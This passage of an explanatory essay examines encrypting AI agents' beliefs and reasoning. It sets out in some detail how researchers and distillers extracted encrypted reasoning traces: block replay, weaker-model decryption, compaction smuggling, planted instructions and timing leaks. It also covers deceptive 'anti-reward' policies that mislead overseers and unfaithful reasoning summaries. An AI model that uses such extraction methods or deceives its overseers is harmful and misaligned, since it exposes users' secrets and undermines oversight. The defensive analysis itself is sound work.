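Those two values of n matter because the US encryption standard ML-KEM uses 256 and both THEMIS and Cachemir use 65,536. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers, some of whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, the speed-up applies as n grows. ML-KEM becomes more secure by adding components rather than by increasing n, so the new attack needs much more computation. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations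 even against the smallest version of the standard.

The large n and few components of homomorphic encryption are therefore a reason to examine it closely. But CIRG's estimate covers only the US standards, and no one seems to have published a similar one for homomorphic schemes. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that parameters other than n, such as the size of the errors, also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and CIRG expects the quantum attack to improve.

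A separate line of attack uses ordinary computers and builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives such an attack on Ring-LWE under certain assumptions. The note offers the derivation for mathematicians to review and does not claim that the attack is practical.

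None of this affects Paillier's scheme, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. But a large quantum computer could factor them with far less effort than the new lattice attack requires. In either case, an operator could store encrypted beliefs now and decrypt them if an attack becomes practical later. This is a serious risk for the medical records in a clinician's assistant, though it hardly matters for a price limit that expires on Friday.

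### Keys, timing and the overseer

Even with unbreakable encryption, someone has to hold the key. Anyone who steals it can read the agent's current beliefs and any encrypted copies made earlier. Replacing the key protects only what the agent encrypts afterwards. The owner could split the key with an overseer so that neither can decrypt anything alone, but then neither can respond to a problem while the other is unavailable.

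The operator can also learn things without decrypting anything. Das and colleagues note that private systems may still reveal the length of the text, the number of tokens and the amount of communication. Fan and colleagues treat the prompt's length and the running time as public, and don't try to defend against attacks that use them. If the buying agent writes 100 tokens when its reports agree and 600 when they conflict, the operator can tell from the length that they conflict. Padding every trace to 600 tokens would hide this, but at 100 seconds a token, it would add nearly 14 hours to each 100-token trace.

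An overseer needs the key to read an agent's encrypted beliefs, which are otherwise no more readable than a neural network's weights, even if they were written in plain language. But holding the key makes the overseer another target for thieves.

A compromise would be to run the checks under encryption too and decrypt only the answers. For example, the overseer could learn whether the agent ever bought a part at a price its own beliefs didn't justify, without seeing the beliefs or the price limit. This works for questions someone thought to ask in advance. An agent that mistook a copied report for new evidence would pass the price check, because its beliefs did justify the price. To find the mistake, the overseer would have to read the reports.

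## Encrypted reasoning in commercial systems and how it was read in 2026

Running a whole language model under encryption is too slow for ordinary use, so commercial developers encrypt only the model's reasoning trace, and only while the customer holds it. This hides the trace from the customer but not from the operator, which is the reverse of what the factory's owner would want from belief encryption. Still, nothing closer to Wen's idea is in wide use. In 2026, at least three groups of outsiders read such traces without the key.

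### How the encrypted blocks work

Suppose the buying agent runs on a model rented from one of these developers. The factory's software reaches the model through an API, an interface for programs. A supplier asks 70 for the part. The agent has one good report, so the model works out in its reasoning that the part is worth up to 81.8, and it decides to offer 60. The exchange then continues like this:

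1. The developer's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the offer, sometimes adding a summary that the factory can read.
2. The factory's software stores the encrypted block with the rest of the conversation.
3. When the supplier replies, the software sends the whole conversation back, including the block.
4. The server checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and passes the text to the model, which carries on from its earlier reasoning.

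*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for this design. First, it keeps the reasoning confidential, because the factory never has the key. Second, it protects the reasoning from changes, because each block carries an authentication tag, a code that the server computes with the key and that stops matching if anyone alters a single character. Without the tag, a customer could steer the model by adding to its past reasoning, as Okcu and colleagues did. Third, the developer doesn't have to store the reasoning between requests, which suits customers who don't want it to keep any of their data.

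Reasoning traces are especially useful to rivals for distillation because a student model can imitate every step, not just the final answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, states that Anthropic found a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic blamed the Chinese developer DeepSeek for an earlier campaign of over 150,000 exchanges that targeted Claude's reasoning, among other things.

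### A block that worked in any conversation

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green described a weekend of experiments on blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. (This is not the Green who studied personal data in reasoning traces.) Whenever he changed any of the encrypted data, the server rejected the block. But it accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in a different session, and even from a different account. OpenAI's servers also accepted blocks from a different model.

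Green concluded that each company was probably using one key for all its customers. A shared key need not be a serious flaw if the authentication tag also covers where the block belongs. Encryption of this kind has four inputs:

block = encrypt(key, nonce, reasoning, context)

The nonce is a fresh number for each block, which makes identical texts look different once encrypted. The context stays readable, but the tag covers it, so nobody can change it unnoticed. The developers haven't published their designs, but the blocks' behavior suggests that the context could include the model's name and the format version, but nothing that tied the block to one account or conversation. The tag therefore proved that the developer had produced the block, but not whom it was produced for.

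To test whether models used the replayed blocks, Green had one session reason about a social security number, then sent the block to a new session on another account. In the new session, GPT-5.5 produced the same number unprompted. But when Green had told the first session to keep the data from the user, the second session mostly followed that instruction too.

Green reported the results to both companies. OpenAI called the report unreproducible, and Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable and published the work partly so that someone else could try to extract the hidden text.

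### Reading a strong model's reasoning through a weaker one

Panfilov and colleagues read a strong model's encrypted reasoning by using a cheaper model from the same company. Developers train their best models not to disclose their reasoning, and may also scan requests and replies for attempts to extract it, but their cheaper models often have weaker defences. The servers would decrypt the strong model's reasoning block for the cheaper model, so the researchers gave the cheaper model the block and got it to copy out the contents as if they were its own reasoning.

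The table shows how freely blocks moved between models in July 2026.

| Provider | Which models could use another model's blocks | Model that copied out the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any Claude model tested could use any other's, except those from Claude Fable 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 models could use each other's and those of earlier GPT models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Any Gemini model tested could use any other's | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

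The attack was easiest with Haiku, where one fixed prompt worked on every block in the main comparison. Luna had better defences, and the researchers had to adapt their approach to each block.

The researchers had no original traces to check the recovered text against, so they compared its length with the token counts the developer reported for the hidden reasoning. On 120 programming problems, the two were usually about the same. A loose paraphrase of the same length would pass this test. But some recovered traces contained keys and personal details that appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, which makes it less likely that the weaker model was making up plausible reasoning.

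Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would cost about $720. An attacker who collected blocks from other people's published logs wouldn't need to query the strong model, so a developer monitoring that model for suspicious requests wouldn't detect the attack.

The same method exposed information that a model had withheld from its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, but its reasoning described how thieves steal particular cars. Attackers could also plant instructions inside a block, and a victim's model would later treat those instructions as its own earlier reasoning.

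### Passwords in published sessions

Programmers often publish records of their agents' sessions so that others can examine or continue the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks. A language model searched the decoded text for private information and found at least one real sensitive item in 4.9% of the sessions, but in only 0.3% of the blocks.

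The researchers recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. Some of the personal information belonged to invented people in benchmark tests, but genuine users' sessions contained:

- 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys
- 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses

Of the 704 private items in the reasoning from genuine sessions, 64 were absent from the visible chat. A thief could probably have found at least part of most of the other 640 by reading the log. The 64 are more worrying because a user who carefully checked the visible text would still have published them. Some may have come from the agent's memory, and others may have stayed in the reasoning after the user removed them from the chat.

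Asking the agent to remove private data sometimes caused a leak. The model reread the conversation and, in its hidden reasoning, listed the passwords it was supposed to delete. Open models in the *Leaky Thoughts* study made the same kind of mistake, but users of the commercial models couldn't see that it had happened.

The factory that owned the buying agent could have made the same mistake. If it had sent the supplier a log to settle an invoice dispute, it might have deleted every visible mention of its price limit but left the encrypted block in place. Before the developers fixed the flaw, the supplier could have recovered the limit of 81.8 from that block for a few cents.

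Panfilov and colleagues told the three companies before publishing, and by August their attack no longer worked.

### The July campaign

Others had already used a similar method on a large scale. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports the timeline that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September. The company traced the first activity to 1 July, about a month after Green's post, though the timing doesn't show that the operators had read it. OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign.

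The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that they "did not break our encryption" or gain direct access to stored conversations. That is true, but the encryption still didn't keep the reasoning secret. In another instance of the confused deputy problem, the server decrypted each block because it was valid, then gave the text to a model that the operators could persuade to repeat it.

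OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. OpenAI published no technical evidence for this, as CyberScoop points out, and wasn't sure that all the activity was connected.

Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs that Kimi K3 had learned from other companies' hidden reasoning. They gave it the first 1% of a Claude Opus 4.8 reasoning trace and had it write the rest and the answer. On 29 of 30 exam questions, its answer shared more words and short phrases with Opus's answer than it did without the fragment. A control model, Inkling, hardly changed. In a related test, a fragment from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol moved Kimi's reasoning towards Sol's style.

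These results suggest distillation, but the researchers warn that the evidence can't establish it. They tested few questions, and their analysis doesn't address how Moonshot might have obtained any traces.

### Tying each block to where it came from

The most thorough remedy would be to keep the reasoning on the developer's server and give the customer only a random reference number. A thief with a published log would then have nothing to decrypt. But the developer would have to store every trace, and customers who don't want it to keep their data would have to either allow this or do without stored reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI still use encrypted blocks but have restricted where they work.

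A block can be tied to an account by putting the account's identifier in the context that the tag covers. The server then compares that identifier with the account sending the block. This adds little overhead, and it would stop the supplier from reading the factory's log. It wouldn't stop a distiller, who normally produces blocks on their own account. It also prevents a colleague with a different account from continuing a shared session. 许 reports that Anthropic reduces that inconvenience for Claude Sonnet 5.5 by tying the reasoning to the customer's organization.

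Tying a reasoning block to a model stops a weaker model from reading a stronger one's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that Claude Fable 5.1 can read blocks from earlier models, but earlier models can't read blocks from Fable 5.1. Many developers switch to a cheaper model for routine steps. When they switch down from Fable 5.1, the cheaper model doesn't receive Fable 5.1's reasoning, and by default the API drops those blocks without telling the developer. Fable 5.1 can read the blocks again if the conversation returns to it.

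The strictest check ties a block to the conversation before it. On newer Claude models, the server checks whether the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If any of these have changed, that block and every later one become invalid. The developer can choose whether the API returns an error or drops the invalid blocks. An attacker therefore can't move a block into a new conversation designed to make the model reveal the block's contents.

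This check causes the most trouble for legitimate developers. Suppose the factory's software puts today's date in the system prompt. When the supplier replies the next morning, the date has changed, and the agent loses its reasoning about the offer or stops with an error. Shortening old tool results, summarizing early messages on the customer's own computer or adding a tool partway through the conversation can have the same effect. Developers have to rewrite such software so that it only adds new material to the end.

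Anthropic at first made the check the default only for accounts created from 31 August 2026, so a developer testing an application with an older account could miss errors that customers with newer accounts got. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all API accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses and gives developers other ways to support them.

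The check could also help with the secrets that Otroshi Shahreza found still present in old reasoning. Deleting the original record invalidates all the reasoning that came after it, so the model can't repeat the secret from that reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues propose a more flexible version, in which each block's context contains a short code that depends on the user, the session and the previous block:

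code = H(user, session, H(previous reasoning, salt₂), salt₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The salts are extra values added to the calculation. With some more record-keeping, the server could confirm the order of the remaining blocks even after the developer dropped old ones. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in order and then ask for the reasoning, but copying a single block would no longer be enough.

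None of these checks protects blocks that people have already published in the old format. To protect those, the developer has to refuse to decrypt anything that uses the old keys, which also prevents customers from resuming old sessions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers could prove that they own a session and get new blocks for it.

### Detecting and discouraging extraction

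Anthropic also tries to recognize requests for hidden reasoning, whatever block they use. 许 describes a two-stage classifier that flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, even when they block a request by mistake. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business.

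Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that the new methods have cut distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens. The estimate depends on Anthropic recognizing distillers, so it would miss anyone who passed for an ordinary customer.

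### A way around OpenAI's first fix

Two weeks later, the security firm Xint published another way to read OpenAI's traces. According to *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026), Xint found this method in August, after OpenAI had blocked the earlier attack. The method used compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. OpenAI encrypts the shortened version too.

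The attack had three stages:

1. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol solve a problem and kept the encrypted reasoning.
2. They asked for a compaction and got the model to preserve the reasoning in it word for word. OpenAI's fix didn't prevent this because the model doing the compaction was the one that had produced the reasoning.
3. They gave the encrypted compaction to two older models, which copied out its contents.

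OpenAI had restricted which models could read a reasoning block, but the restriction didn't apply to any text copied from the block into a compaction. Information-flow control is meant to prevent this kind of gap. In FIDES, a summary keeps the restrictions on its source. If the compaction had done the same, the two older models couldn't have read the copied text.

OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October, without disclosing what it was, and paid Xint a $6,000 reward. Xint showed that the attack worked but didn't report anyone else using it. Anthropic's check on earlier messages might have stopped Xint's published version, because Xint removed the original problem from the conversation before asking for the compaction.

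### What OpenAI's 0.2% means

On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a wider group of defences. According to O'Shei's summary in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), the API now drops any reasoning that follows an edited message, much as Anthropic's does. Classifiers also scan what a model sends to outside tools, in case it includes its reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

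日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) notes that these figures are averages and that GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The model was therefore released after the August fix, and more than half of OpenAI's test attacks still worked on it.

The 16,000 prompts from late July would have given the operators 8,640 traces at the old success rate and 32 at the new one. That drop would make collecting a large training set much harder. But an average of 0.2% could mean that every method almost always fails, or that one method in 500 always works. Attackers who found a method that always works would use it every time. Xint's attack was such a method until OpenAI fixed it.

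Better encryption can't remove the underlying weakness. A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so anyone who can persuade the model to repeat that reasoning can read it too. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call the blocks "semi-hidden" and advise users never to rely on them to store confidential information. (Outsiders can also approximate a model's reasoning from its answers and summaries, without using the blocks.)

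Green demonstrated a slower leak that doesn't require the model to repeat anything. An attacker asks the model to do a long calculation if one bit of a secret is 1 and a short one if it is 0, and not to reveal the result. The attacker can then infer the bit from the size of the encrypted block, the number of tokens or the time the reply takes. Green used this method to recover secrets from an application's instructions, though not the companies' own system prompts. Tying blocks to accounts, models or conversations does not prevent this leak.

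### What customers can't check

O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning from customers who pay for the tokens, because a faulty agent may run longer if they can't see its mistakes.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the summaries shown to customers can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. On one mathematics problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical solution, but in the decoded trace, the model had recognized the problem and stated the correct answer before it began the calculations. The researchers report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but don't estimate how common they are.

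They suggest that developers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Rivals would have less to gain from those traces, and many more people could check how the models behave.

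## What hiding an agent's internals can achieve

A supplier can still make offers and see which ones the factory's buying agent accepts, even if access control protects the factory's price limit, the developer keeps the agent's reasoning on its own servers, and no supplier has ever seen a log.

### What a few offers reveal

If the agent accepts any price up to a fixed limit, the supplier can find that limit by halving the range with each offer. An agent with a limit of 81.8 accepts 50 and 75, refuses 87.5, accepts 81.25, and refuses 84.38, 82.81 and 82.03. After these seven answers, the supplier knows that the limit is between 81.25 and 82.03. In general, k answers narrow a range of 100 to

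100 / 2ᵏ

which is about 0.8 for seven answers. The supplier has to make each offer in a fresh session, so that the agent doesn't remember the earlier ones, and has to back out whenever the agent accepts.

Most of the profit comes from the first few answers. The table shows the profit that the earlier seller, which has no costs and makes one final offer, can expect if it collects some answers before making that offer. If it could read the limit, it could expect 50.

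| Answers collected | Range left | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 44.1 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 49.6 | 0.4 |

With three answers, the seller gains about three quarters of what it would gain by reading the file. Hiding the price limit therefore does little unless the owner also restricts how often the seller can try.

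Random answers slow the supplier down but don't stop it. Suppose the agent accepts a price p with probability

1 / (1 + e^((p − 81.8)/10))

It then accepts a price of 70 about 76% of the time and a price of 90 about 31% of the time. At 81.8 it accepts exactly half the time, so a supplier with enough sessions can still find the limit. The owner also sometimes overpays and sometimes loses a good deal.

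The supplier can't tell from the limit alone why the agent stops there. This agent values a working part at 100 and puts the chance that the supplier is reliable at 0.818, but an agent that valued the part at 81.8 and had no doubts about the supplier would give the same answers. The supplier can distinguish the two by offering a full refund if the part fails. This removes the risk, so the agent will pay up to the part's full value. The supplier could find that this value is about 100 with seven more offers, then divide 81.8 by 100 to get the agent's estimate of the chance that the supplier is reliable.

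### Inferring goals from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning does this for more complicated agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem and describes all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

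Many reward functions always fit the same observed behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Later methods than Ng and Russell's choose between the candidates by adding assumptions. Some look for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Others assume that the agent makes mistakes, like the buyer with random answers, but makes them less often when they would lose it more reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer can narrow down the goals of this type of agent by watching it in sufficiently different environments. The refund offer narrows down the buyer's goals in the same way.

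More environments don't help if the observer can't assume that the agent is competent. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns:

policy = planner(reward)

The planner is whatever turns goals into actions, including any biases. For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The buying agent's answers fit at least three explanations:

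- It wants a reliable part at a sensible price and chooses well.
- It wants the exact opposite and always chooses what is worst by its own standards.
- It wants nothing, and a fixed rule produces its answers.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and the fixed rule is about as short as a description of the behaviour can be. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about how machines might learn human values, but their argument applies to any agent whose competence is unknown.

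The ambiguity matters much more to an overseer than to a supplier. All three explanations predict the same answers to the same offers, and the supplier only needs to predict answers. An overseer wants to know what the agent would do with more ability or in a new situation, and the explanations make different predictions about that. If the owner hides the agent's internals from everyone, the overseer loses more than the supplier does.

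Researchers have also inferred goals from the output of language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic text and then tried to recover the reward from what the models wrote. The recovered reward predicted human judgements with up to 85% accuracy and worked about as well as the original for training new models. An outsider trying to discover an unknown goal would have a harder task, because the researchers knew in advance that the goal concerned toxicity and could compare text from before and after the training.

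Overseers can use the same technique. *IR³* (2026) infers a reward from how training changed a model's responses to find reward hacking, where a model gets high scores through a shortcut its developers didn't intend. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same behaviour.

### Recovering a floor plan from a robot's policy

An agent's behaviour can reveal its world model as well as its goals. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained simulated robots to reach a goal in 20 buildings, each a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The robot sensed its distance from obstacles in eight directions. The attacker couldn't see the robot's network but could ask what the robot would do in any position. The attacker also knew the rewards, the goal's position and some general rules of building layout, such as walls being one cell thick.

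The attack worked like this:

1. Generate random floor plans that follow the rules.
2. Train a robot on each plan and compare its choices with the target's.
3. Keep the plans whose robots behave most like the target.
4. Combine and slightly alter those plans to make new ones, then repeat from step 2.

After a little over an hour, an attacker who could see the probability of each of the robot's actions had 95.83% of the cells right on average, or about two mistakes per building. An attacker who could see only the action the robot chose had 89.55% right. Random search got 68.55% and 61.31%, respectively.

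The attack worked because the robots had memorized their buildings. One robot kept to its old route even after the researchers removed all the obstacles. Pan and colleagues expect their method to fail against a robot that had learned to plan its way through any building. An agent with a separate world model should behave like that robot, so its policy would reveal less about where it was trained. But someone who stole its world model would have the map, so access control on that file would matter more than it did for the memorizing robots.

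Later attacks recovered information about training data instead. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested whether an outsider could tell if particular sequences of experience were in an agent's training data, and found this easier with a group of sequences than with one. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reconstructed a robot's camera images and almost all its actions from its training updates. This second attack requires access to the updates, which the robot's behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

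### Disguising goals

If an agent's behaviour reveals its goals, its owner could try to make that behaviour less informative. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested differential privacy, which adds noise so that similar reward functions lead to similar policies. They trained agents with eight such methods in 24 small grid worlds, then used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards. The reconstruction error didn't depend on the strength of the privacy setting, so stronger settings gave no extra protection. The reconstructions may still have been inaccurate.

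Another approach is to have the agent act as randomly as possible while still earning some minimum reward. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) proved in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* that this fails against an observer who knows the resulting policy and uses a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Better actions are still more likely than worse ones, so the observer recovers a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. The proof holds however low the owner sets the minimum, as long as the agent does better than chance.

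Chirra and colleagues propose that the agent should mislead observers instead. Their example is a forest ranger whose patrols could show poachers where the animals are. A ranger who sometimes patrols empty areas makes those areas look valuable. Their algorithm adds an "anti-reward" that draws the agent towards routes that are bad for its real goal, while guaranteeing a minimum expected reward. The algorithm hid the true reward better than the earlier methods, even from observers who allowed for deception.

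This defence lowers the agent's performance and also misleads an overseer who watches only the agent's behaviour. The owner therefore has to let the overseer read the agent's goals directly.

### Reconstructing hidden reasoning

In 2026, researchers decoded blocks of reasoning that the developers had encrypted. Two other groups got useful reasoning without using any encrypted blocks.

In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) got models to write out their reasoning in the visible answer. Before each question, they gave the model worked examples from another model that included the reasoning in the answer, in a layout familiar from programming. Many models continued the pattern. They used only open-weight models, so they could record the hidden reasoning and compare it with what the user saw.

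The researchers scored overlap from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words that two texts share. For Qwen3-14B, the visible reasoning scored 0.32 against the model's normal hidden reasoning, compared with 0.17 when the researchers just asked the model to repeat its reasoning. Two hidden traces that the model produced for the same question under different prompts scored only 0.40 against each other. Results varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.36, while the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.09.

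Lu and colleagues then trained a smaller student model on the elicited reasoning, and report that it reached 96.7% of the performance of a student trained on the real traces. That figure overstates the benefit because it includes what the student could already do. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student's scores on five benchmarks added up to 133.8 before training, 161.9 after training on elicited traces, and 167.4 after training on real ones. The elicited traces therefore produced about 84% of the improvement that the real ones did. The share was much smaller on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where the elicited traces raised the score from 35.9% to 41.1% and the real traces raised it to 49.3%.

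Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, didn't need the model to reveal any reasoning beyond its usual summary. Their method, trace inversion, has four steps:

1. Collect questions, reasoning and answers from an open model, and have another model summarize the reasoning.
2. Train an "inversion model" to write the full reasoning when given only the question, summary and answer.
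3. Send other questions to the target, GPT-5.4 mini, and give its summaries and answers to the inversion model.
4. Train the student on the reasoning that the inversion model writes.

Collecting 10,000 summaries and answers cost $173. The table shows how a student model, Qwen2.5-7B, performed after different kinds of training. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench also covers physics and chemistry.

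| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructed reasoning, inversion model trained on R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| A small 1.5-billion-parameter model's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructed reasoning, inversion model trained on the small model | 73.2% | 31.6% |

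The student gained 4.8 points compared with no training. The rise from 68.4% to 76.0% is larger because training on answers alone had made the student worse. An attacker who already had R1 could have got 72.2% by using its reasoning directly, and would have gained nothing on JEEBench by querying GPT-5.4 mini. The method helped more when the attacker's own model was weak. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be most useful when the target is much stronger than anything the attacker has.

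They can't tell whether the reconstructed reasoning matches GPT-5.4 mini's, and say that this doesn't matter to an attacker who wants a better student model, though it would matter to most other people. The inversion model receives only the question, summary and answer, so it can't recover a password that appears in none of them. Given the buying agent's offer of 60, it could write a sensible explanation of the price but could produce the 81.8 only by chance. Elicited reasoning comes from the target model and might contain such secrets, though Lu and colleagues didn't test for them.

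A reconstruction is also poor evidence of why an agent acted as it did. R1's real traces contain false starts, while the reconstructed ones mostly go straight to the answer. Zhang and colleagues think this directness is why the reconstructions sometimes trained a student model better than the real traces did. But an overseer trying to find where an agent mistook a copied report for new evidence would need to see the false starts.

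### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, so that only the key has to stay secret. Security engineers have since extended this principle to systems in general, and they criticize systems that depend on nobody knowing how they work as "security by obscurity".

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this experience to AI. It accepts that hiding a system's design makes an attacker's job harder, since the attacker first has to work out the design. But it warns against relying on secrecy, because owners who do so may feel safer than they are, and outsiders who might have reported a flaw can't examine the design.

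The main example is anonymized data. Organizations used to remove the names from film-viewing histories, census data and student records and publish the rest, confident that nobody could identify the people in them. From the late 1990s, researchers showed that those people could be identified. No anonymization technique was perfect, and organizations could not take back the data they had already published.

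Defences for AI agents often fail against adaptive attacks, which attackers design with a particular defence in mind. Cleaning an agent's camera images protected the Dreamer agents less once the attacker accounted for the cleaning. Acting randomly doesn't hide an agent's goals from an observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning. OpenAI's first fix for replayed reasoning blocks failed when Xint's researchers moved the reasoning into a compaction, even though OpenAI hadn't published the fix's design.

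*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a continuing arms race over jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Rescorla doubts that jailbreaking will become hard soon, if ever.

Examples like these exaggerate the failure rate somewhat, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works. They are still a reason to prefer defences that work even when the attacker knows about them. FIDES meets this standard, since its designers assume that the agent's configuration is public. A server that takes a user's permissions from a signed credential also meets it. Three objections to applying the principle to AI concern what happens after a leak, how much time secrecy gains, and who needs to read what.

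### Secrets that nobody can replace

Kerckhoffs's principle works well when the key is small and easy to change, because the owner can secure the system again after a theft by changing the key. A trained model has no such key, since its world model and many of its goals are spread across billions of numbers. Rescorla puts the cost of training them at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and adds that a model can't be "unreleased". Even if the developer trained a replacement, attacks calculated on the stolen model might still work on the replacement, as they did between the four Dreamer agents.

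A single theft of a model's weights would permanently defeat any defence that depends on their secrecy. This is a good reason to guard the weights, but also a reason not to build such defences.

An agent that keeps its beliefs and goals in text holds secrets that differ in how easily the owner can replace them after a leak. If someone steals the login for the factory's bank account, the owner can change the password. If a supplier learns the price limit, the owner can write a lower number in the file, but the part is still worth 100 to the factory and the supplier knows it. If a clinician's assistant leaks a patient's medical history, nobody can replace it.

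System prompts are an especially poor place to keep secrets. Rescorla notes that researchers have repeatedly extracted them and that an attacker needs to succeed only once. OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it to enforce security, which is another reason to keep the price limit in a separate program.

Goals are a more serious exception to the principle. A measure of success often stops being useful once people know about it, whereas a good cipher still protects messages when everyone knows how it works. If the buying agent ranks suppliers by their number of good reports, a supplier who knows this may work on collecting good reports instead of making better parts. Hall and colleagues say this problem has no good analogue in security. They still see important benefits in disclosing what an AI system optimizes, because an analysis that leaves it out is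 likely to be seriously incomplete.

### How much time secrecy buys

Secrecy can be useful even if it is temporary. If the price limit expires on Friday, the owner only needs to hide it until then. If the agent considered only one offer a day from each supplier, the seven-offer search would take a week. A supplier with seven accounts could finish in a day, so the owner would have to count offers across all the accounts that might belong to one supplier.

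Secrecy can also make an attack require much more practice. In the football experiments by Casper and colleagues, attackers who couldn't see inside the target's network needed ten times as much practice as those who could. That is a real obstacle for someone who has to practise against a live agent, where each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but it matters less to someone who can run the same agent privately as often as they like.

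Attackers can already learn a lot about a commercial model through ordinary use. Developers can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but a distillation campaign is small compared with normal traffic. Rescorla compares the more than 3 million exchanges in a campaign that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI with the 2 billion queries that OpenAI reportedly handled daily in 2025. Distillers can also spread their questions over many accounts and mix them with harmless ones.

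Extra time helps only if the defender uses it. OpenAI had Matthew Green's warning about replayed reasoning blocks roughly a month before the July campaign, but the distillers' method still worked.

### What different readers need

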